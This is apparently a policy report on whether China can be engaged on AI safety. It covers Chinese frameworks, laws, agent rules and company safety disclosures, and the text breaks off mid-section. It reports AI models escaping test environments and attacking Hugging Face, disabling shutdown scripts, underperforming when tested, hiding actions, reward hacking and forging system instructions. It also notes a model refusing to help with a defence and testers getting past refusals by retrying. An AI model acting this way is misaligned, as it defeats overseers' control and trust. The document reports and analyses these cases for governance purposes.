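# Can China be engaged on AI safety, and what would separate governance regimes look like?

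## Who would be engaging whom, and about what?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest general-purpose AI models. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and some can already break into computer networks. Scientists, diplomats and heads of state have looked for ways to handle such dangers jointly, while the two governments compete over the technology and write separate rules for it. It is unclear how far the Chinese government and Chinese companies will take part in joint work, and what will happen to safety if the two countries, each with its partners, govern AI separately.

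### Talking, exchanging, committing

In this debate, engagement means contact intended to reduce AI risk, and it has three levels. At the lowest, officials or scientists tell each other what worries them and what they intend to do. At the next, they share something useful, such as a method for testing whether a model can write a working cyberattack. At the highest, a government or company promises to do or not do something, and others can tell if it breaks the promise.

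People who argue about whether China "can be engaged" often have different levels of engagement in mind. Someone who thinks talks with Chinese officials are sensible and take little effort may not disagree at all with someone who thinks no Chinese promise on AI would hold.

The official dialogue has a little of each level. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 10 November 2026, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). One purpose is to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, which is talk. Bessent also expected the two sides to swap practices for testing advanced models before release, which is exchange. And they had agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which is a modest commitment because neither side promises to build anything differently. (Bessent spoke of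 "superintelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) When President Trump agreed on the channel with President Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", and doubted that they would take place if China were equally far ahead, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *US can hold AI talks with China*. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of field reports on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese contacts who were willing to cooperate but did not expect the United States to honour an agreement.

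### Four risks

Four dangers come up repeatedly. The first is cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits software flaws for whoever is directing it. The second is biological and chemical weapons, since a model could give a novice the expert help normally needed to make a pathogen or poison. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The fourth is accidental military escalation, which could happen if AI in a weapon or command system misreads events, or moves so fast that two armed forces are fighting before anyone has decided to.

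The evidence is strongest for cyberattack. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real operations. The report's evidence on biology is weaker. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. China nominated a member of the panel that advised on the report, so its list of dangers is not purely Western.

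Loss of control looked mostly theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Graylin and colleagues, an American closed model refused to help with the defence, and a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did the work instead.

The two governments rank these risks differently, and part of the difficulty is vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in Chinese policy it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to protection from runaway AI. The visitors to Shanghai disagreed about how much this has changed. Alvin Wang Graylin came away thinking that Chinese regulators still care mainly about controlling information, and that proposals about loss of control would fail but proposals for joint work against criminals and terrorists might succeed. Paul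 Triolo saw a real shift, and quoted a leading safety researcher who quipped that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Both may be right, since Graylin was describing regulators and Triolo was describing a speech by Xi and the research community around it.

### Who does what

The two sides do not line up office against office.

| Job | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the overall line | Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping | White House |
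| Leads the official talks | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with trade negotiator Li Chenggang | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer |
| Regulates public AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | No single federal regulator |
| Controls exports | Ministry of Commerce | Department of Commerce |
| Tests models | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
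| Meets foreign safety institutes | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | CAISI |
| Builds the strongest models | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai), ByteDance | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

The negotiators are finance and trade officials, which affects what they discuss. When they met in New York in September 2026, Greer said American export controls were not on the AI agenda, as The Business Times reported in *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Yet export controls and blacklists were the main grievance Graylin heard in Shanghai.

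CAC is the Chinese body with the most direct power over AI products, and it is also an arm of the Party. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that in China, "human control" of AI, a phrase Chinese and Western officials both like, effectively means control by Party bodies such as CAC. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under CAC's guidance and turns broad requirements into technical ones.

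Several ministries also have a stake. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China abroad and has dismissed American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry. Its affiliated research academy, CAICT, tests models and writes policy reports. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage, so any exchange about offensive hacking skills would overlap with its work.

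China has no single counterpart to foreign AI testing institutes, because the work is split among different bodies. CnAISDA, launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, presents itself as one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies whose main function was to represent China abroad. Its phone number and address belonged to Tsinghua University. It had well-connected people, including former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and the government's apparent approval, but it did not test models itself.

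Some of its members do, and the most capable is probably Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models of its own and runs OpenCompass, a system that scores models on hundreds of benchmarks. But Triolo points out that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can legally require companies to let it examine their models before release, and that it competes with the companies whose models it might examine.

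CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. It tests American and Chinese models, sometimes with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which made Chinese models famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1 and which Graylin says is now partly state-owned. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family, which has been downloaded nearly a billion times. Moonshot (the Kimi models) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (the GLM models), are younger specialist firms, and ByteDance is the company behind TikTok. Most of these companies' best-known models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. The leading American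 models are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's own service. There are exceptions in both countries. Alibaba kept its largest Qwen3 model closed, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* points out, and several American companies publish weights.

### A gap of months

How much China's conduct on AI matters to others depends on how good its models are. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open-weight models, measures how many days they lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the closed model that had already reached the same score on a fixed benchmark index, then counts the days from that model's release to the publication of the open model's weights. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the project, gives the figures for 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight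 model, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi's weights had come out 64 days after an earlier Claude model with an equal score. By December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had been released.

Three months is on the short side of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In cyber skills, the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In the spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening, though an independent index showed it holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Benchmarks may also understate the gap.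 Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in use, and likens benchmarks to take-home tests, which are easy to cheat on.

A model that lags by only months can also be far behind in the most dangerous capabilities. CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards blocked none of the hacking work.

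A fair estimate for December 2026 is that Chinese models trail American ones by about three months in general ability and about half a year in cyber skills. That may be a comfortable commercial lead, but it is a thin safety margin, because a capability that worries an American laboratory in January could be in a Chinese model by the summer. If that model is open-weight, the developer cannot take it back. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and in July 2026 estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. A long attack run with that model cost them an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for the American models they tested. Epoch AI's researchers later used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox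 security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

Most people don't have the hardware to run Kimi K3. The model fills about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup calls for 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But a government, a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent that hardware.

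If Chinese models trailed American ones by five years, American regulators could deal with each new danger at home, and defenders would finish patching their systems long before a Chinese model posed the same danger. With a gap of months, a rule that binds only American companies delays the danger only briefly. Chinese officials face a similar problem, because new capabilities and new kinds of accident usually appear first in American laboratories, which Chinese rules can't bind.

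### Different laws and bifurcated governance

In September 2026, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems" and expected the talks to cover both open and closed models, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US open to discussing shared AI risks with China* (2026). Bifurcated governance means two separate sets of AI rules, standards and institutions, one centred on the United States and one on China, with other countries aligning with one or the other.

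Full bifurcation would go beyond the ordinary differences between countries' laws. British and American AI laws differ, yet the two countries' institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published a single document, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), whose results officials in either country can use. Under full bifurcation, a safety test done in Shanghai would have no standing in California, and vice versa. Each side would have its own terms for the same accident, and neither would have a duty to warn the other.

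The two situations differ, then, in whether the rulebooks connect. Speakers at one Shanghai session that Graylin and colleagues describe made this argument by analogy with private international law, which determines which country's rules apply when a dispute crosses a border. Countries manage such disputes without merging their legal codes. The speakers said AI regulators could likewise keep their own rules if they agreed on interfaces, such as a common vocabulary for incidents, a reporting form and a threshold for when a report is due.

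The split between governance regimes is therefore a matter of degree. Two regimes that differ on nearly everything could still follow a small set of common rules or procedures. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would be part of that set if officials on both sides use it.

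## What is the Chinese government doing about the risks of advanced AI?

China has no national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a business news report from November. The government has published voluntary guidance on most of the dangers that Western researchers write about. It enforces binding rules, mainly on what chatbots tell the public, and is drafting stricter ones, including some for AI systems that act on their own. How worried the government looks depends a good deal on which documents one reads.

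### One word for safety and security

Translation makes the documents harder to judge because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The word appears twice on the title page of the newest guidance, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), and the English version has "Safety" in the document's name but "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote it. TC260 called the first version the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) in English, while the state news agency Xinhua announced it as a framework on "security governance" in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024).

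*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who tells a company to guarantee the *anquan* of its model may mean that the model must not wipe a user's files, that hackers must not be able to hijack it, or that it must not help anyone organise against the Communist Party. Sometimes the official means all three. Always translating the word as "safety" makes Chinese policy look closer to the concerns of a Western AI laboratory than it is, while using only "security" makes it look like little more than censorship.

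### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 has issued a framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, CAC. The frameworks list the risks, pair them with technical countermeasures, and set out what developers, regulators and users should do.

Version 1.0 covered flaws in the technology, such as biased data, and harm from how people use it. It also said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, called its treatment of frontier risks substantial.

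In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 added wider effects on society, such as job losses, Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, wrote in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). It also divided the risks into finer classes and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The loss-of-control scenario became more specific, with an AI gathering resources and seeking power after a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. The drafters also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on CAC's website later linked to threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

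TC260's Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 and describes much of what had been hypothetical as having already happened. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that were ordered to shut down but altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. In other reported cases, models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some, trying to raise their test scores, exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of it and got into real systems outside. The passage names no company, but the last case closely resembles the escape of OpenAI's models in July and their attack on Hugging Face. Version 3.0 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests harder to trust.

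The framework's preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself recursively. It calls only for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this tendency will outrun human foresight and control. Elsewhere, however, the framework asks developers to validate safety during training, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. It also promises to study common principles for handling "catastrophic" AI risks, but does not set any.

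The grading scheme rates AI systems on dimensions that include where they are used, how intelligent they are and how many people use them, and countermeasures should match the grade. A fairly simple system that runs a power grid could therefore rank above a much more intelligent one that writes advertisements. This is sensible for most products but works badly for loss of control, because a very capable unreleased model could score low on both where it is used and how many people use it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has instead proposed that extra checks begin once a model shows specified dangerous abilities, wherever it is running.

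Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, get the most new attention. TC260 describes four ways in which they go wrong:

- Someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- The agent misreads what the user wants, drifts off course, or lets an attacker replace its goal.
- A tool or plug-in that the agent calls has been tampered with and feeds it false data.
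- The agent's memory becomes corrupted, or leaks.

An appendix on managing these risks takes up 14 pages of the English text, more than the other two appendices together. The document also warns that an agent with a legitimate job could decide on its own to attack a computer network, and then do it.

### What has legal force

None of this is legally binding on companies. Wen calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products, so companies have reason to read it carefully, but they can't be fined for ignoring it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as a choice by CAC, which has not rushed to write more binding law since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates.

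| Legal force | Instrument | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 (2024–2026) | The whole range of risks, including loss of control |
| Ministry guidelines | Agent policy (May 2026) | Detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents |
| Binding | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Assessment and filing before release, training data, content |
| Binding | Labelling rules | Marking AI-generated content |
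| Binding | Amended Cybersecurity Law (in force since 1 January 2026) | General support for AI research, ethics rules and risk monitoring |
| In preparation | Mandatory national standard on agent safety | Safety of agents |
| In preparation | Comprehensive AI law | Data, computing power, algorithms and safety across a system's life |

The strongest binding rules apply when a model is released. Companies must register most new public-facing models with the government, and the models must first pass a battery of tests (Chan 2026, *China is scared of AI*). Zhao notes that the interim measures also cover how a company handles and annotates its training data, and that regulators can inspect both the data and the algorithms.

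But the measures apply because a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. A developer could train a very capable model, run it as an agent on its own servers for months and owe the regulator nothing under them. That is a large gap for anyone worried about loss of control. OpenAI's models were in a company test, not in a public service, when they escaped in July. Nor do the Chinese rules give an outside evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory while a model is in training. (Amodei wants American companies to accept such evaluators, but when Zhao made the comparison in September that was a proposal and not American law.)

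Chinese legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law to add passages on AI research, ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China judged that the amendment is mainly a policy signal, creates no new binding duties for AI developers and does not directly address dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### Agents and "operational loss of control"

The government introduced more specific rules in response to an agent tool called OpenClaw. Many Chinese users downloaded it early in 2026, and warnings followed within weeks. The industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged risky versions in February, according to AI Safety in China. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play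 on the tool's name, which drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

In May, CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It names four security risks: data poisoning (planting false material for the system to learn from), manipulation of algorithms, system vulnerabilities, and "operational loss of control". Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, intervening when it occurs, and recovering from it. Users should know what an agent decides by itself, and they keep the final say.

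The fourth category treats loss of control as a practical engineering problem. In the 2024 framework, losing control meant a future AI competing with humanity for power. The agent policy lists it alongside software bugs as a fault in a running product, with remedies an operator could apply quickly. This is probably the right place to start, since agents that exceed their instructions already exist and a self-aware AI does not. But the approach assumes that the operator can see the problem, and only four months later TC260 was describing models that hide what they have done. Having the final say also may not give a user much control when an agent makes thousands of small decisions an hour.

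It is unclear how binding the policy is. Reuters calls it "guidelines" in the version carried by The Straits Times and "rules" in the version carried by The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard, which would settle the question for AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

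In March TC260 also set up a separate working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to AI Safety in China, its vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, the research academy CAICT, an institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. The police therefore help to write the standards for AI *anquan*, alongside people who test models for deception. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and looking into ways that countries could recognise each other's test results.

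### The law that officials keep promising

Chinese officials promised throughout the year to work on AI legislation. The justice minister did so in March, a deputy in May, a senior diplomat at a UN meeting in August, and Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency on 3 November. Wang said the government would speed up a basic, comprehensive law and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. The legislation is also meant to promote AI. In May, the deputy promised a law on the "sound development" of AI alongside one on drones and other low-altitude aircraft, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.

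Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese account of Wang's remarks, adds that companies would get transition periods and that regulators would open "sandboxes" in which firms in a given industry can experiment and make mistakes under supervision. Developers and operators would also have to be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. This last duty could matter more to foreigners than anything else in the plan, because the Chinese government can only warn Washington of an accident it knows about, and a company that has just lost control of an agent has strong reason to keep quiet.

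Legal scholars are trying to get extreme risks covered in any national AI law. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in the spring on two groups that write model laws, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other at the China University of Political Science and Law. The first wants developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, to monitor for and prevent catastrophes that could result from loss of control or cascading failures. The second wants accountability for extreme risks and oversight from training to retirement. According to the newsletter, a national law, if there is one, was more likely than before to cover such risks, but it was unclear whether or when one would pass.

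### What the leaders say, and what CAICT ranked

President Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026, according to AI Safety in China. He told the audience in Shanghai that the authorities should watch both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and that AI should "always remain under human control". Both terms match the names of risk classes in the framework of TC260, a standards committee, so the committee's vocabulary had apparently reached the top of the Party. In September, version 3.0 of the framework in turn adopted nearly the same line about human control.

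On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes, evade safety limits and attack real production systems. On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said governments should strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026).

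Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had written in CAC's own magazine two days earlier, and his priorities were different. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks, starting with a direct threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He feared that hostile forces would use AI to mass-produce political rumours. The second risk was cyberattack, and he cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of a new level of hacking skill. The article then covers espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, algorithms in "social governance" and military use, but it does not mention escaped AI. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* concluded that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political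 control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry.

One would expect roughly this from a spy chief, but he also endorsed development in the same article, calling innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). TC260 uses a similar order in version 3.0, where promoting innovation is the first task.

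State researchers have been even less concerned about the most extreme scenario. Some months before the July escape, a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, published a long safety report acknowledging that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. CAICT generally approaches AI from the standpoint of industry. The foreword to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes safety as a core that companies should build into the "flywheel" of innovation and adoption so that the industry keeps growing.

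Chan's explanation for this calm is that Chinese companies think rapid AI self-improvement is a long way off, because they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, and that policymakers seem to agree. But according to the preface to version 3.0, there are already signs of self-improvement. Opinion may have changed over the summer, or different offices may disagree. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan thought that before Mythos, safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but the government had not made up its mind.

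CAICT's ranking and the September warnings are compatible. The ranking concerned general intelligence that permanently escapes human control, while Wang Lihong was talking about today's models breaking into other people's servers. An official can think the second is urgent and the first remote, and the agent policy seems to reflect that view. But ranking risks by near-term likelihood is a flawed approach, because safeguards against an unlikely catastrophe may take years to build, and a government that waits until it looks likely could start too late.

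### Is official "safety" mostly control of speech?

Critics say the Chinese state's main aim in what it calls AI safety is to protect itself. Chan writes that China's AI regulations generally target political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the "wrong" things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and anything that could set off a mass movement against the Party. If this is right, a foreign government that works with China on "AI safety" might end up helping to improve censorship.

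Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and prioritize them. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, makes a similar point in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks China takes the risks seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem.

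Version 3.0 mostly supports Tse. Speech is a side issue in its account of what can go wrong inside a model, where an attacker may trick the model into producing "illegal information", or bad training data may have the same result. An engineer at an American laboratory could have written the entries on deceiving testers, resisting shutdown and breaking out of a sandbox. The drafters are also fairly even-handed about open and closed models, complaining that outsiders can't audit the safety rules of closed models and admitting that users can strip the safeguards from open ones. But the entries on supply-chain risks are political, because the drafters accuse "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off chips, software and services. To adopt TC260's list as it stands, an American negotiator would have to accept that American policy is an AI safety risk.

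Enforcement supports the critics. The examples in People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* are all about content. Police in Jiangsu province detained a man who had used AI to make up a story that two officials had been punished for disciplinary violations. A Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for building an app that produced obscene material, and they appealed. CAC penalised accounts that used AI to imitate public figures in misleading marketing. Some of these cases would be offences in many countries, but none involves a dangerous capability or a model that resists its operators.

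A foreign government has good reason to think Chinese technical experts see the same dangers it does, but much less reason to assume that Chinese regulators police them. The regulators could start fairly quickly if their superiors told them to, because the government already makes companies submit most public-facing models for testing before release and could add a test for hacking skill or deception to that process.

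Some of the tests have been announced but not yet run. In February CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Its published results for the first quarter covered agents on phones and other devices, and many of these agents could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. Its test plan for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new categories, and according to the newsletter it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results.

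## How seriously do Chinese AI companies treat safety?

Chinese regulators mostly check what a chatbot tells the public, so developers largely decide whether anyone tests a new model for hacking skill, help with weapons or a tendency to deceive. They have promised to test their models, but they publish very little about what they find, and their models' safeguards generally look weaker than those of the leading American models. Some companies did noticeably more in the second half of 2026, though, and Moonshot ran an experiment on its own model that American developers could usefully copy.

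### The promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-backed trade body. They promised to assess a model's safety before releasing it and to keep testing it throughout its life, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The continuing tests include red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and checks on alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. The companies also promised to fix vulnerabilities promptly. They committed to dedicated safety teams and better data security as well, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025).

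The alliance updated the text in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, and five more companies signed. Under the new version, signers agree to look more closely at "risks related to the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, and the wording doesn't support a much stronger reading.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signers promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in Seoul that safety might not be the most urgent problem but was extremely important and needed preparation in advance.

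The AIIA pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote have no equivalent of that last promise. A company could test a model, find that it is very good at hacking hospitals, release it anyway and still have kept its pledge to test. Frontier safety policies of the Seoul type try to close this loophole by stating in advance what happens after a bad result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation group METR, describes policies that specify when to test and under what conditions to halt development or deployment.

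By November 2025 at least 12 companies worldwide had such policies, more than double the number a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The clearest Chinese example is a framework published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, neither of which is a commercial developer. It sets "yellow lines", which call for extra safeguards, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. They offered it as a model for companies to adopt.

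Chinese companies know what a policy of this kind looks like. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from a committee of the Chinese-run conference. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and having a way to shut the system down. But the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any institution's position, so the companies made no commitments by taking part.

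American companies' policies are no longer purely voluntary either. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Some of the difference between Chinese and American companies now comes from the law, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies before California required it.

### What the companies publish

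SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had results out by launch day. SemiAnalysis counted any score for harmful answers, privacy or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), but not a general assurance that the model had gone through safety training.

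The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because they averaged about 95 releases each and nobody writes a safety report for every minor variant of a model. SemiAnalysis also gave no American figure for comparison. A more damaging finding, which doesn't depend on the number of releases, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for dangerous capabilities across cyberattack, biology and loss of control. The leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

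Concordia AI had earlier used a fairer method, counting by company. Of 13 leading Chinese developers, nine had published technical reports by mid-2025, and three of those nine gave specific safety results. None reported results on loss of control or on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to ZDNet Korea.

A company may run tests without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking skill and the ability to copy themselves, but did not publish the evaluations.

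The companies are more open about reward hacking, which is when a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. In a 2016 example from OpenAI, a program playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, searched the Chinese companies' 2026 technical papers for evidence of reward hacking and security incidents. The table draws mainly on his *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

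| Developer | What it has disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The most detailed account of agents misbehaving in training | Its tests for hacking and self-replication |
| Moonshot | Crashes during Kimi K3's training; hacking scores for K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3's tendency to look for answers outside the test environment |
| Zhipu | Agents seeking answers outside the test environment | Its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 found, since removed |
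| Alibaba | A comparison of Qwen3.8 with Zhipu, OpenAI and Anthropic models | Whether the models' attempts to leave the test environment succeeded |
| MiniMax | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots | Whether its agents tried to leave the test environment |

DeepSeek reported that its model had tried to forge official system instructions and had brought down internal systems. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the company's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents. This work is useful but is weak evidence of concern about safety. A coding agent that fakes its results is a bad product, so DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to fix the problem even if nobody there worried about losing control of an AI. Its disclosure of the incidents is stronger evidence, because it had much less reason to publish embarrassing results.

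Alibaba researchers found that a competitor's model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was the most prone of those they tested to try to leave the test environment for answers, though Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. Kimi K3 did leave a misconfigured test environment in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* and Colville. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already reported escapes in which their models went on to hack outside institutions.

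No Chinese developer has disclosed an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, and Colville found no outside evaluator with evidence of one. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies in China must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. The public first heard about the Hugging Face attack from the victim, before OpenAI published its own account, and a Chinese victim might well keep quiet.

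The disappearance of Zhipu's list of flaws from its website suggests that the companies don't always decide for themselves what to publish. Zhipu had said that the list contained only flaws that were already public. Its website now says that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that even a company that wants to disclose information needs the government's permission.

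### Moonshot's experiment

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. During this extra training, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company attributed this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

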